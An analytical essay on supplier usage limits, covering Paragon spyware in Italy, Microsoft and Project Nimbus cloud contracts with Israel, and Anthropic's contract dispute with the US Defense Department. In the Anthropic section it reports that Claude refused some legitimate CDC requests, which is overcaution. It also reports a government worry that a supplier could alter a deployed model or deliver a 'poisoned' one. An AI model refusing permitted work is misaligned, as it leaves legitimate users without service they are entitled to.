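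On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users in various countries, including seven with Italian numbers, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. The Italians who came forward included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage.it, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea Saving Humans, a charity that rescues migrants at sea. According to Courthouse News, the Guardian reported within a week that Paragon had dropped Italy as a client for breaking the contract's terms of service and ethical framework.

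The Italian government told parliament on 12 February that no contract had ended. Two days later, COPASIR says, Paragon and the two agencies agreed not to use Graphite on new targets while the committee investigated. The contracts then ended, on 12 April according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025). COPASIR's report describes this decision with an impersonal phrase, roughly "it was decided", so it is unclear from the report who made it.

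Paragon gave its own account on 9 June, four days after the committee's report became public. It said it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato "in violation of Italian law and the terms of the agreement", and had cancelled the contracts when the authorities declined, according to LaPresse's *Spyware, Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025). Paragon had an obvious commercial interest in this account. The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit* reports that no spyware maker had ever before publicly acknowledged dropping a government client over abuse.

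The department that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies confirmed that it had rejected the offer, calling such checks invasive and unverifiable. The objection had merit, because a foreign company that reads an agency's logs may learn whom the agency is watching, and the agency cannot be sure how the company will use that knowledge. But the refusal meant that only the Italian state had examined the records of its own conduct.

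### What the committee found lawful

Under Italian law, an agency needs approval from the prosecutor general at Rome's Court of Appeal to intercept live communications. It needs only the prime minister or a delegated official to authorise the copying of messages already stored on a phone, which would otherwise be a crime. The committee read the files on Casarini and Caccia and concluded that the agencies had followed both procedures.

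The committee was in effect calling the operations lawful under a procedure that it thought parliament should change. It noted a 2023 ruling by Italy's Constitutional Court that stored messages count as correspondence, whose secrecy the constitution protects unless a judicial authority issues a reasoned order, and it recommended extending the prosecutor's approval to stored messages. Access Now's *No normalising spyware* (2025) objects that the committee never clarified the legal basis for treating the activists' work as a threat to national security.

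The dates in the report also conflict. The operation that covered Casarini and Caccia is listed as ending in May 2024, but the official responsible approved the use of Graphite in it on 5 September 2024, and AISI's server showed activity against both men on 14 December. The May date may be a mistake. If it is correct, the agency was using spyware for an operation that had ended seven months earlier.

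### Lawful, but allowed by the contract?

The contract banned the use of Graphite against human rights activists, even with a valid authorisation, and Casarini and Caccia worked for a charity that rescues people at sea. Witnesses told the committee that the agencies had complied with the contract because they had monitored the two men over activities potentially related to irregular immigration, not in their capacity as activists. The committee reported this argument without challenging it.

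The agencies read the ban as depending on why they chose a target. If it instead depends on who the target is, the surveillance broke the contract whatever the reason for it. The wording, as COPASIR paraphrases it, favours the second reading, because the word "simply" limits the ban on harming people for their religion or politics but not the ban on targeting journalists and activists. The agencies' argument in effect applies the word to the ban on targeting journalists and activists. The full contract is confidential and may contain a definition that supports the agencies' reading.

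Under the agencies' reading, the clause would also prohibit very little, because a security service can nearly always give a reason for surveillance other than the target's activism, much as India could give a peaceful reason for exploding a nuclear device. The stricter reading has a drawback too, because an agency couldn't use the tool on an activist who really was running a smuggling ring, though it could still use other methods such as an ordinary phone tap. A buyer could reasonably object to that, but should have done so before signing.

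The prosecutor general's approval cannot settle this question, because a prosecutor who authorises an interception applies Italian statutes and has no reason to consult a software licence. An operation can therefore be lawful in Italy and still breach the licence. No court or arbitrator has publicly ruled on whether this one did. On 19 June, Paragon spoke of "suspected misuse that exceeded the usage conditions defined in the contract", as quoted in LaPresse's *Spyware case, Paragon* (2025). But its statements that month concerned the surveillance of journalists and don't show whether it accepted the agencies' reading of the ban on targeting activists.

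### Three phones in one night

The committee was more definite about Cancellato, concluding that Italian intelligence had not used Graphite against him. Its members visited both agencies, searched the Graphite database and audit log for his number, and found neither the number nor any request for permission to monitor him. The committee could not establish whether his phone had been infected or, if so, by whom, because the evidence at that point was little more than WhatsApp's warning. It noted that Paragon's foreign customers were free to target Italian numbers.

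Prosecutors in Rome and Naples have since obtained better evidence. They had police specialists and university professors examine the phones of seven people who had filed complaints. The experts found traces of malware on the Android phones of Casarini, Caccia and Cancellato, according to Sky TG24's *Caso Paragon, pm* (2026). All three infections apparently dated from the early hours of 14 December 2024, and the experts thought they might belong to a single campaign. The prosecutors then examined AISI's Graphite server, which held records of that night's operations against Casarini and Caccia but none against Cancellato, according to a joint note quoted by the Italian journalists' union FNSI in *Caso Paragon, depositata ai pm la consulenza* (2026).

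Sandro Ruotolo, an opposition member of the European Parliament, asked in Fanpage.it's *Paragon, Ruotolo (Pd): "Confermata infiltrazione sul telefono di Cancellato"* how one campaign could leave two targets in the agency's records but not the third. A foreign customer may have attacked Cancellato on the same night by coincidence, or the server's records may be incomplete. The timing makes a coincidence hard to believe, but there is no direct evidence that anyone altered the records. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had also identified a second Fanpage.it journalist as a target. Its *Graphite Caught* treats the two Fanpage.it journalists as a separate cluster of cases, which fits a different customer somewhat better.

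Paragon could probably help to resolve this, and in June 2025 it promised to cooperate if it received an official request. Italian prosecutors sent requests to Israel. Punto Informatico's *Israele ostacola le indagini italiane sul caso Paragon?* reported in April 2026 that they had received no answer, and *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported that they still had none in June. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, suggests that Israel may be blocking the reply because it considers the company strategically important. If Mack is right, Israel is helping to hide evidence of a breach of its own end-use certificate, which it has the power to punish.

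### Paragon's American contract

In 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. The public description lists a "fully configured proprietary solution", with a licence, hardware, maintenance and training, but does not specify what the product does. The Biden administration almost immediately paused the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order. The order bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. A federal agency therefore has to consider what a supplier's other customers do, which neither Israel's certificate nor a contract of sale would normally require.

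The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, two months after Paragon had publicly accused Italy of a possible breach. On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved spyware for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. He wrote that any use would "comply with constitutional requirements" and be coordinated with ICE's legal office. Representative Summer Lee complained that Lyons had not explained who could be a target or what law allowed it, according to NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026). The public knows of a limit applied by ICE's own lawyers, but does not know of any limit in the contract.

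NPR took the letter as the first sign that ICE was using Graphite. But in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) cites a procurement notice showing that the contract closed on 20 January, ten weeks before Lyons's letter. The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party. Lyons may have been describing another company's product. The matter was still open in July, when CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reported the senator's demand.

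NSO Group is also trying to regain access to the American market. It has hired a close ally of President Trump as its chairman and is lobbying to end the export restrictions. If companies can regain access this way, the threat of losing it is a weaker deterrent.

### What a supplier can see

Paragon told the Italian committee COPASIR that it plays no part in how customers use Graphite and does not know whom they target. This suits Paragon, but customers want it too. The committee asked for and received assurances that the company could not see the content of Italian operations. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to buy a system that showed its targets to a foreign company. But this secrecy also prevents the supplier from checking whether a customer is keeping its promise not to target journalists.

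Defenders of such sales can reply that a supplier doesn't need to watch every operation if it has reliable logs, a way to audit them and the power to switch off access. Graphite is at least designed to keep reliable logs. Each operator logs in with a username and password, and an audit log records every operation and any access by Paragon's technicians. According to COPASIR, the customer can delete the data it has collected but not the entries in the audit log.

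However, the log sits on the customer's own servers. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware* (2025) argues that the lack of a delete button does not make a log tamper-proof, and that only an independent forensic analysis could establish whether anyone had altered it. The committee searched the logs in May 2025, more than three months after the story broke. Osservatorio Nessuno has no evidence of tampering, but a log is weak evidence when the suspect has held it for that long. A supplier could make the log more reliable by having the system send an encrypted copy of each entry to an outside body, which would open the copies only in a dispute.

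Logs can also conflict with Italian law, which requires the agencies to destroy intercepted material after an operation. The committee worried that systems like Graphite might store data that an agency cannot erase without the supplier's help. The requirement protects the people under surveillance, but if applied too broadly it would also destroy the evidence that they were targeted. The law would need to make agencies delete the content of messages but keep the record of who was targeted and when.

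An audit depends on the customer's consent unless the contract requires it. Paragon said it had offered Italy a check, and Italy turned it down. If the contract had included a right to inspect after any credible report of misuse, Italy's refusal would have been a breach, whatever the logs contained. An agency would more readily accept an inspector with a security clearance from its own country than an engineer from Tel Aviv.

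A supplier can switch off access without the customer's consent, as Microsoft also did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. This gives the supplier leverage over a customer that depends on the product, but Italy lost fairly little. AISI's contract ended only about seven months before it was due to expire in November 2025. Cutting off a customer also does not establish what the customer did, and may remove its last reason to cooperate.

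A supplier also has to suspect misuse before it can demand an audit or stop serving a customer. In Italy the first warning came from WhatsApp, which was protecting its own users and had no part in the sale. COPASIR thought such warnings could expose legitimate operations, and asked parliament and the government to consider having an official body check whether surveillance is lawful before a company notifies the target. Under such a rule, Casarini and Caccia might never have received the message that started the inquiry.

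## Cloud computing: Microsoft, Google and Amazon contracts with the Israeli state

A spyware customer runs the software on its own servers, but a cloud customer rents storage and computing power on machines the supplier operates. The supplier therefore has its own records of what the customer bought and can usually cut off access. The Israeli state buys cloud services under two nearly opposite arrangements. Microsoft sells to the Ministry of Defense on its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and in September 2025 it disabled some services for one military unit. Google and Amazon supply the government under a contract called Project Nimbus, which reportedly bars them from restricting how the state uses their products.

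### What Microsoft's terms prohibit

The Ministry of Defense buys software, professional services, AI services such as translation, and space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft (2025) says the ministry has to follow the same usage policies as any other customer. It summarizes these policies as banning any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects individuals in a way "prohibited by law".

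It is unclear whether the reference to law also limits the ban on harm. If the ban covers all harm, an army could hardly use Azure to plan any attack. If it covers only unlawful harm, its scope depends on which law applies, and Microsoft's statement doesn't specify whether that is Israeli law, the law of the country where the servers are located or the international law of armed conflict.

The ban on mass surveillance is more specific. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. The ban doesn't depend on national law, so a government cannot expand its permitted use by amending a statute. But Microsoft's public statements on the case don't define "mass" or "civilians", so it is unclear how the ban applies to surveillance that falls between tapping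 one suspect and recording a whole population.

### The first review and the stored phone calls

Microsoft first investigated after employees and the public raised concerns about reports that the army was using its technology in Gaza. It reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name at the time (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

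On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more precise allegation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. On its own servers the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it called suspects. With Azure it aimed to store "a million calls an hour". If accurate, this is mass surveillance by almost any definition, so it mattered less that Microsoft's term was vague.

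The reporters relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands in July 2025. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes, but press reports are still the only evidence for this claim.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said it acted under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, it also denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found, unless the army meant that renting storage from a company does not count as working with it.

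### A finding from business records

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and this time named the law firm conducting it, Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

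The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this type of investigation. Unlike Paragon in Italy, Microsoft did not need the customer's permission to look at this evidence.

Microsoft hasn't published how the reviewers got from these records to their finding, but the basic method is fairly easy to reconstruct. Cloud suppliers generally charge by use, so their accounts show how much storage each subscription used, in which region, and which AI services it ran. The reviewers could check the Guardian's claims about the customer, the location and the amount of data against these accounts. Emails could show what the customer had told Microsoft's staff about the project. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had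 told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that its servers were full and that the files were audio.

Records like these can show what a customer bought, when, and where the data was stored. They may also show what the supplier's employees knew, but not whose voices are in a recording or what an officer did after listening to it. The reporters calculated that 11,500 terabytes would hold roughly 200 million hours of audio, but the same space could hold drone footage or backups, and they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A large bill for transcribing speech would narrow the possibilities but wouldn't identify the speakers.

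This probably explains much of the difference between the two reviews. The first was about whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, which depends mostly on the content of files and the actions of soldiers. The company couldn't see either, so the finding of "no evidence" is weak support for the view that nothing happened. The second review concerned an allegation about storage, which reviewers could at least check against storage records. It has not settled the original question, and Microsoft has never announced a finding that its services contributed to an airstrike.

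Microsoft also did not publicly declare a breach. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary does not report whether or how the ministry replied. Asking the customer to explain is a sensible way to enforce a limit when the supplier has promised not to look at the customer's data, because the customer can look at it. But Microsoft wrote the rule, chose the investigators and decided the penalty, so a customer with an innocent explanation would have had to persuade the company that had just disabled its services.

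### Project Nimbus and "any use of any service"

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract in 2021. It is worth about $1.2 billion and gives the whole Israeli government access to cloud computing and AI. Israel's Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists the Ministry of Defense and the army among the bodies collaborating on the project.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a 63-page overview of the contract that the Israeli government published. According to the overview, the state adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, only these "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. A second document covers the marketplace where ministries buy other companies' software through the Google and Amazon clouds, and rules out any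 restrictions, "including 'permitted use' rules". The Finance Ministry says the adjusted terms themselves are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they contain exceptions.

Google's understanding of the agreement is known only through press coverage of leaked internal reports. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) is based on one written about three months before the award. Google expected "very limited visibility" into how the state would use its software. It also expected that customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer", and that Israel would have exclusive jurisdiction.

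That is a definition of permitted use, and it closely resembles "any lawful use" in later AI contracts. It refers to law without fixing a date, so it is most naturally read as a moving reference. An Israeli court could in principle find that a ministry had broken Israeli law, so the clause isn't strictly self-judging, but somebody would have to bring the case. In December 2020, a Google lawyer warned executives that the company would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses, and that the government could change the contract unilaterally.

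Google says publicly that Nimbus customers agree to comply with its terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy. It also says the contract is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The leaked reports partly support this. They describe unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and the Shin Bet security service, with classified work going to a separate contract.

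The first half of Google's position, that its Acceptable Use Policy applies, is harder to assess. The government seems to have accepted the policy, which forbids violating other people's legal rights. But an internal report written after the award treats it as a rule against things like viruses and sexual imagery, and rates the risk of a breach as relatively low because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". The report also notes that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements "will be interpreted in the way which is the most advantageous to the customer". So even if the policy applies, the government's requirements may override it wherever the two conflict.

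The fullest claim about suspension comes from leaked Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian obtained in 2025, including a finalised version of the contract. According to a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by The Wire, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even if that use breaches their terms of service. On this account, neither company could suspend services as Microsoft did. When reporters asked in 2021 whether a supplier could end the service, a Finance Ministry lawyer replied: "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." According to Google's internal report, Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

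The contract also reportedly makes it harder for foreign courts to find out what is on the servers. Google's reports describe a duty to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for data. When the contract was awarded, The Jerusalem Post's *Google and Amazon win Israel's NIS 4b. Nimbus cloud tender* described a cloud region that would run independently of any other in the world. The newspaper's coverage of the leak describes a "winking mechanism" under which the companies would send the Finance Ministry a coded payment to reveal which country had obtained Israeli data. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and the ministry denied making companies break the law.

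Even a supplier's own employees may be unable to tell it how a state uses its services. Nimbus provides for a team of Israeli staff with security clearances inside Google, who receive information from the state that they cannot share with the company. Microsoft faced a similar problem without a Nimbus contract. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft's headquarters investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used its systems.

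### Why a state wants assured access

A government has good reasons to want terms like those in the Nimbus contract, even though they can easily be read as a licence for abuse. Once a state has moved its tax records and benefit payments onto a foreign company's servers, an interruption could do serious damage, especially during a war. Few finance ministers would accept that risk under a standard contract that the supplier can rewrite.

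In a 2022 opinion obtained by +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry noted that French and German law required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations. The ministry feared that foreign courts could order suppliers to restrict services to Israel, even though voters in those countries have no responsibility for Israel's security.

Microsoft's conduct gives this worry some support. Lawfare describes the episode as a private company using a "kill switch" against a state surveillance programme, and argues that such power brings new responsibilities. The National (2026) reports that protesters occupied Smith's office about a month before the decision. There is no sign that the protest led to the finding, but a defence ministry could fairly object to letting a supplier under that kind of pressure decide alone whether the ministry's intelligence service keeps running.

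Still, a government can have assured access to essential services without unlimited use of every service. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place, so suspension can be partial. A contract could guarantee the tax office's systems absolutely, while allowing a supplier to suspend a single surveillance project after notice and a ruling by an agreed arbitrator. Deciding which services to guarantee would be difficult. An army would put intelligence near the top of the list, and Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that the recorded calls had saved lives by preventing attacks. It would be better for the parties to argue this out before signing than to give one side complete control.

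### How much withdrawal achieved

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army replied when the paper asked about it, according to CBS News. The Guardian also reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August story. Nobody has publicly confirmed where it ended up. If it did go to Amazon under the Nimbus terms, Microsoft's enforcement moved the recordings from a supplier that prohibits mass surveillance to one that has reportedly promised not to interfere. Similarly, when Canada stopped supplying India's nuclear programme, the Soviet Union took its place.

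Moving the data also limits any later inquiry. Microsoft could no longer examine the files, even with the ministry's consent, and could review only its own invoices and emails. A contract could require the customer to preserve a sealed copy of the data, or at least an index, until an investigation ends. Microsoft has not announced such a requirement.

The withdrawal was also narrow. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) called it "a small subset of services to only one unit" and pointed out that most of the military's contract with Microsoft was intact. A narrow withdrawal is not wrong in itself, since the allegation concerned one unit and a company should not cut off a ministry's payroll department over the conduct of its intelligence staff. The lack of disclosure is more troubling. In 2026 Access Now complained that Microsoft had still not disclosed which services it had suspended and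 which remained active, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the measure was.

Campaigners wanted a much wider inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups urged Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked. On 7 May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings.

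Microsoft published its summary the following month, after Covington had finished its work without changing the September findings. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of how employees abroad handle security clearances, and periodic reviews of its policies when circumstances change. It is also training staff on the rules and has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. These measures should help Microsoft notice a problem earlier, perhaps before signing. But none of them gives Microsoft a right to inspect a customer's use after a credible allegation, so a third review would face much the same limits as the second.

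The reporting channel responds to the fact that Microsoft learned of the stored calls from newspapers. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), likewise attributes Microsoft's action to external journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to staff criticism or whistleblowing inside the company. Employees had been protesting for months, but the company acted on an allegation specific enough to check. Unit 8200's project had been running since about 2022, so if enforcement depends on leaks, a breach may come to light years late or never.

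Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after the internal investigation, as did several managers from its governance division. Microsoft put the subsidiary under the management of its French one. The summary published in June doesn't mention the departures.

The commercial consequences may matter more to the next supplier deciding whether to enforce its terms. Globes reported in May that the defence ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. The ministry's technology units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft selling them mainly simpler products such as desktop software.

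## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: the failed negotiation and the court rulings

Microsoft ran the servers an Israeli army unit used, so it could withdraw its services. Anthropic, an American AI company, had no such control over how the US Defense Department used its AI model, Claude. It had only a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that pick and attack targets on their own). In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. The government then banned Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. A court in California has ruled that these actions illegally punished the company, while a court in Washington has upheld part of the government's action.

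### The limits the department had accepted

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by other companies. Those companies agreed to a usage policy that, by January 2026, was looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

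Lin's order does not quote a definition of either term. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance left the term undefined. Without a definition, if an officer searches the location records of a million phones for ten suspects, the officer and a critic could disagree about whether the search concerned ten people or a million.

Anthropic also had no way to check compliance, because it could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov. The system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring software could not block a request. Judge Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". An independent inspector with the right to read the scores might have been able to check compliance, but her account mentions no such inspector.

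The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, the federal government's central purchasing agency agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

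In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

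On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy memorandum required "any lawful use" wording in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". One subsection was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Like the Nimbus terms, the wording is most naturally read as referring to the law as it changes over time. The memo also probably left Michael less room to bargain. Before January he could have accepted an exclusion as a concession to one supplier, but afterwards any exclusion of lawful uses contradicted his department's written policy.

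### Anthropic's case for the two exclusions

Anthropic argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology because "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that legislators did not foresee. A shortage of analysts used to limit how many lawfully collected records anyone could read, but a model can read all of them. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the official using it intended.

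Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

Better models would weaken the argument about weapons and strengthen the one about surveillance. Testing can partly establish reliability, and the department already tested each new Claude model before deploying it, so it could reasonably say that it was able to judge for itself whether a model was fit for a weapon. No test could settle the argument about surveillance, or Anthropic's further statement that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

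Anthropic was declining to provide a service, which is a much smaller power than making law. The department could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This weakens the objection that in a democracy, elected legislators should fix outdated laws, rather than an unelected company.

### The department's case against a veto

The department's best argument starts from the same democratic principle. Congress and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that forbids a lawful operation puts its own judgment above theirs. In an emergency, officers may also have no time to work out what a company's policy means. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, which said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the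 department, "not a tech company".

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology case by case. A limit agreed in advance differs from a veto in the middle of an operation because both sides can plan around it. But Michael said in a court declaration that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had described something closer to a veto. By his account, the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to one of the exclusions. Exceptions would have made the limits more flexible, but a commander who needed one would have had to wait for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions.

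Officials also pointed to two incidents. In one, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice or carelessness. But the incident shows that a model can refuse a legitimate government user, which is a fair concern for a military.

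The other incident was a conversation with a software vendor in which an Anthropic executive, unnamed in the record, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael considered the use "clearly permitted" by the existing terms. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, and the department has not identified anything the company did to stop it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, makes a more careful version of its case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying inside critical systems while reserving control over lawful uses. That objection is a good reason to replace the supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify further action against it.

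### The deadline and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, a threat that is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply chain risk.

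On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, which directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department.

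On 2 March Michael completed a four-page risk memo that described Anthropic as hostile and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

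### What they were fighting over

Michael and Amodei had traded drafts for three months, and even after the ban Michael thought they had nearly agreed on a text, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle. Judge Lin found it plausible that the government would have quietly signed a deal after publicly punishing the company. Her order does not reproduce the last draft, so it does not show which side had changed its position.

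It was harder to settle who would interpret the limits, and neither side's preferred wording did so. Under the old policy, the department and Anthropic could disagree about whether an operation was allowed, and Lin's account mentions no arbitrator. Under "any lawful use", the department's lawyers would be the first to decide what the law allowed. As with Nimbus, a court could overrule them only if somebody brought a case, and a supplier that cannot see how officials use its product will rarely know when it has grounds for one.

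Publicly, the dispute was about whether a supplier could set any limits of its own. The January memo allowed none, and Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. He wrote that the department's position had "never wavered", but the department had worked under a supplier's limits for about two years, and its negotiator kept discussing such limits after the memo. The principle was therefore newer, and apparently more negotiable, than Hegseth suggested.

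### Two designations under two statutes

The department issued two supply chain risk designations, each under a different statute. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the newer statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
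| Scope | The department's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
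| Result | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Anthropic objected to the use of a law against sabotage on a supplier that had openly turned down a contract term. It did not ask either court to make the government buy Claude. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

### The California ruling

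At a hearing on 24 March, Lin said that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Hendrix 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Two days later she issued a preliminary injunction against the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the department free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

Her final ruling in August rejected the designation on almost every ground. She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Michael's memo had argued that restrictive contract terms met the law's definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto", but a company that states its terms openly is not committing sabotage.

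The memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests and approves each new version before it is installed. The government then stopped relying on the memo's claim and argued instead that a future model might be "poisoned" before delivery. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could try the same thing. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the department's terms.

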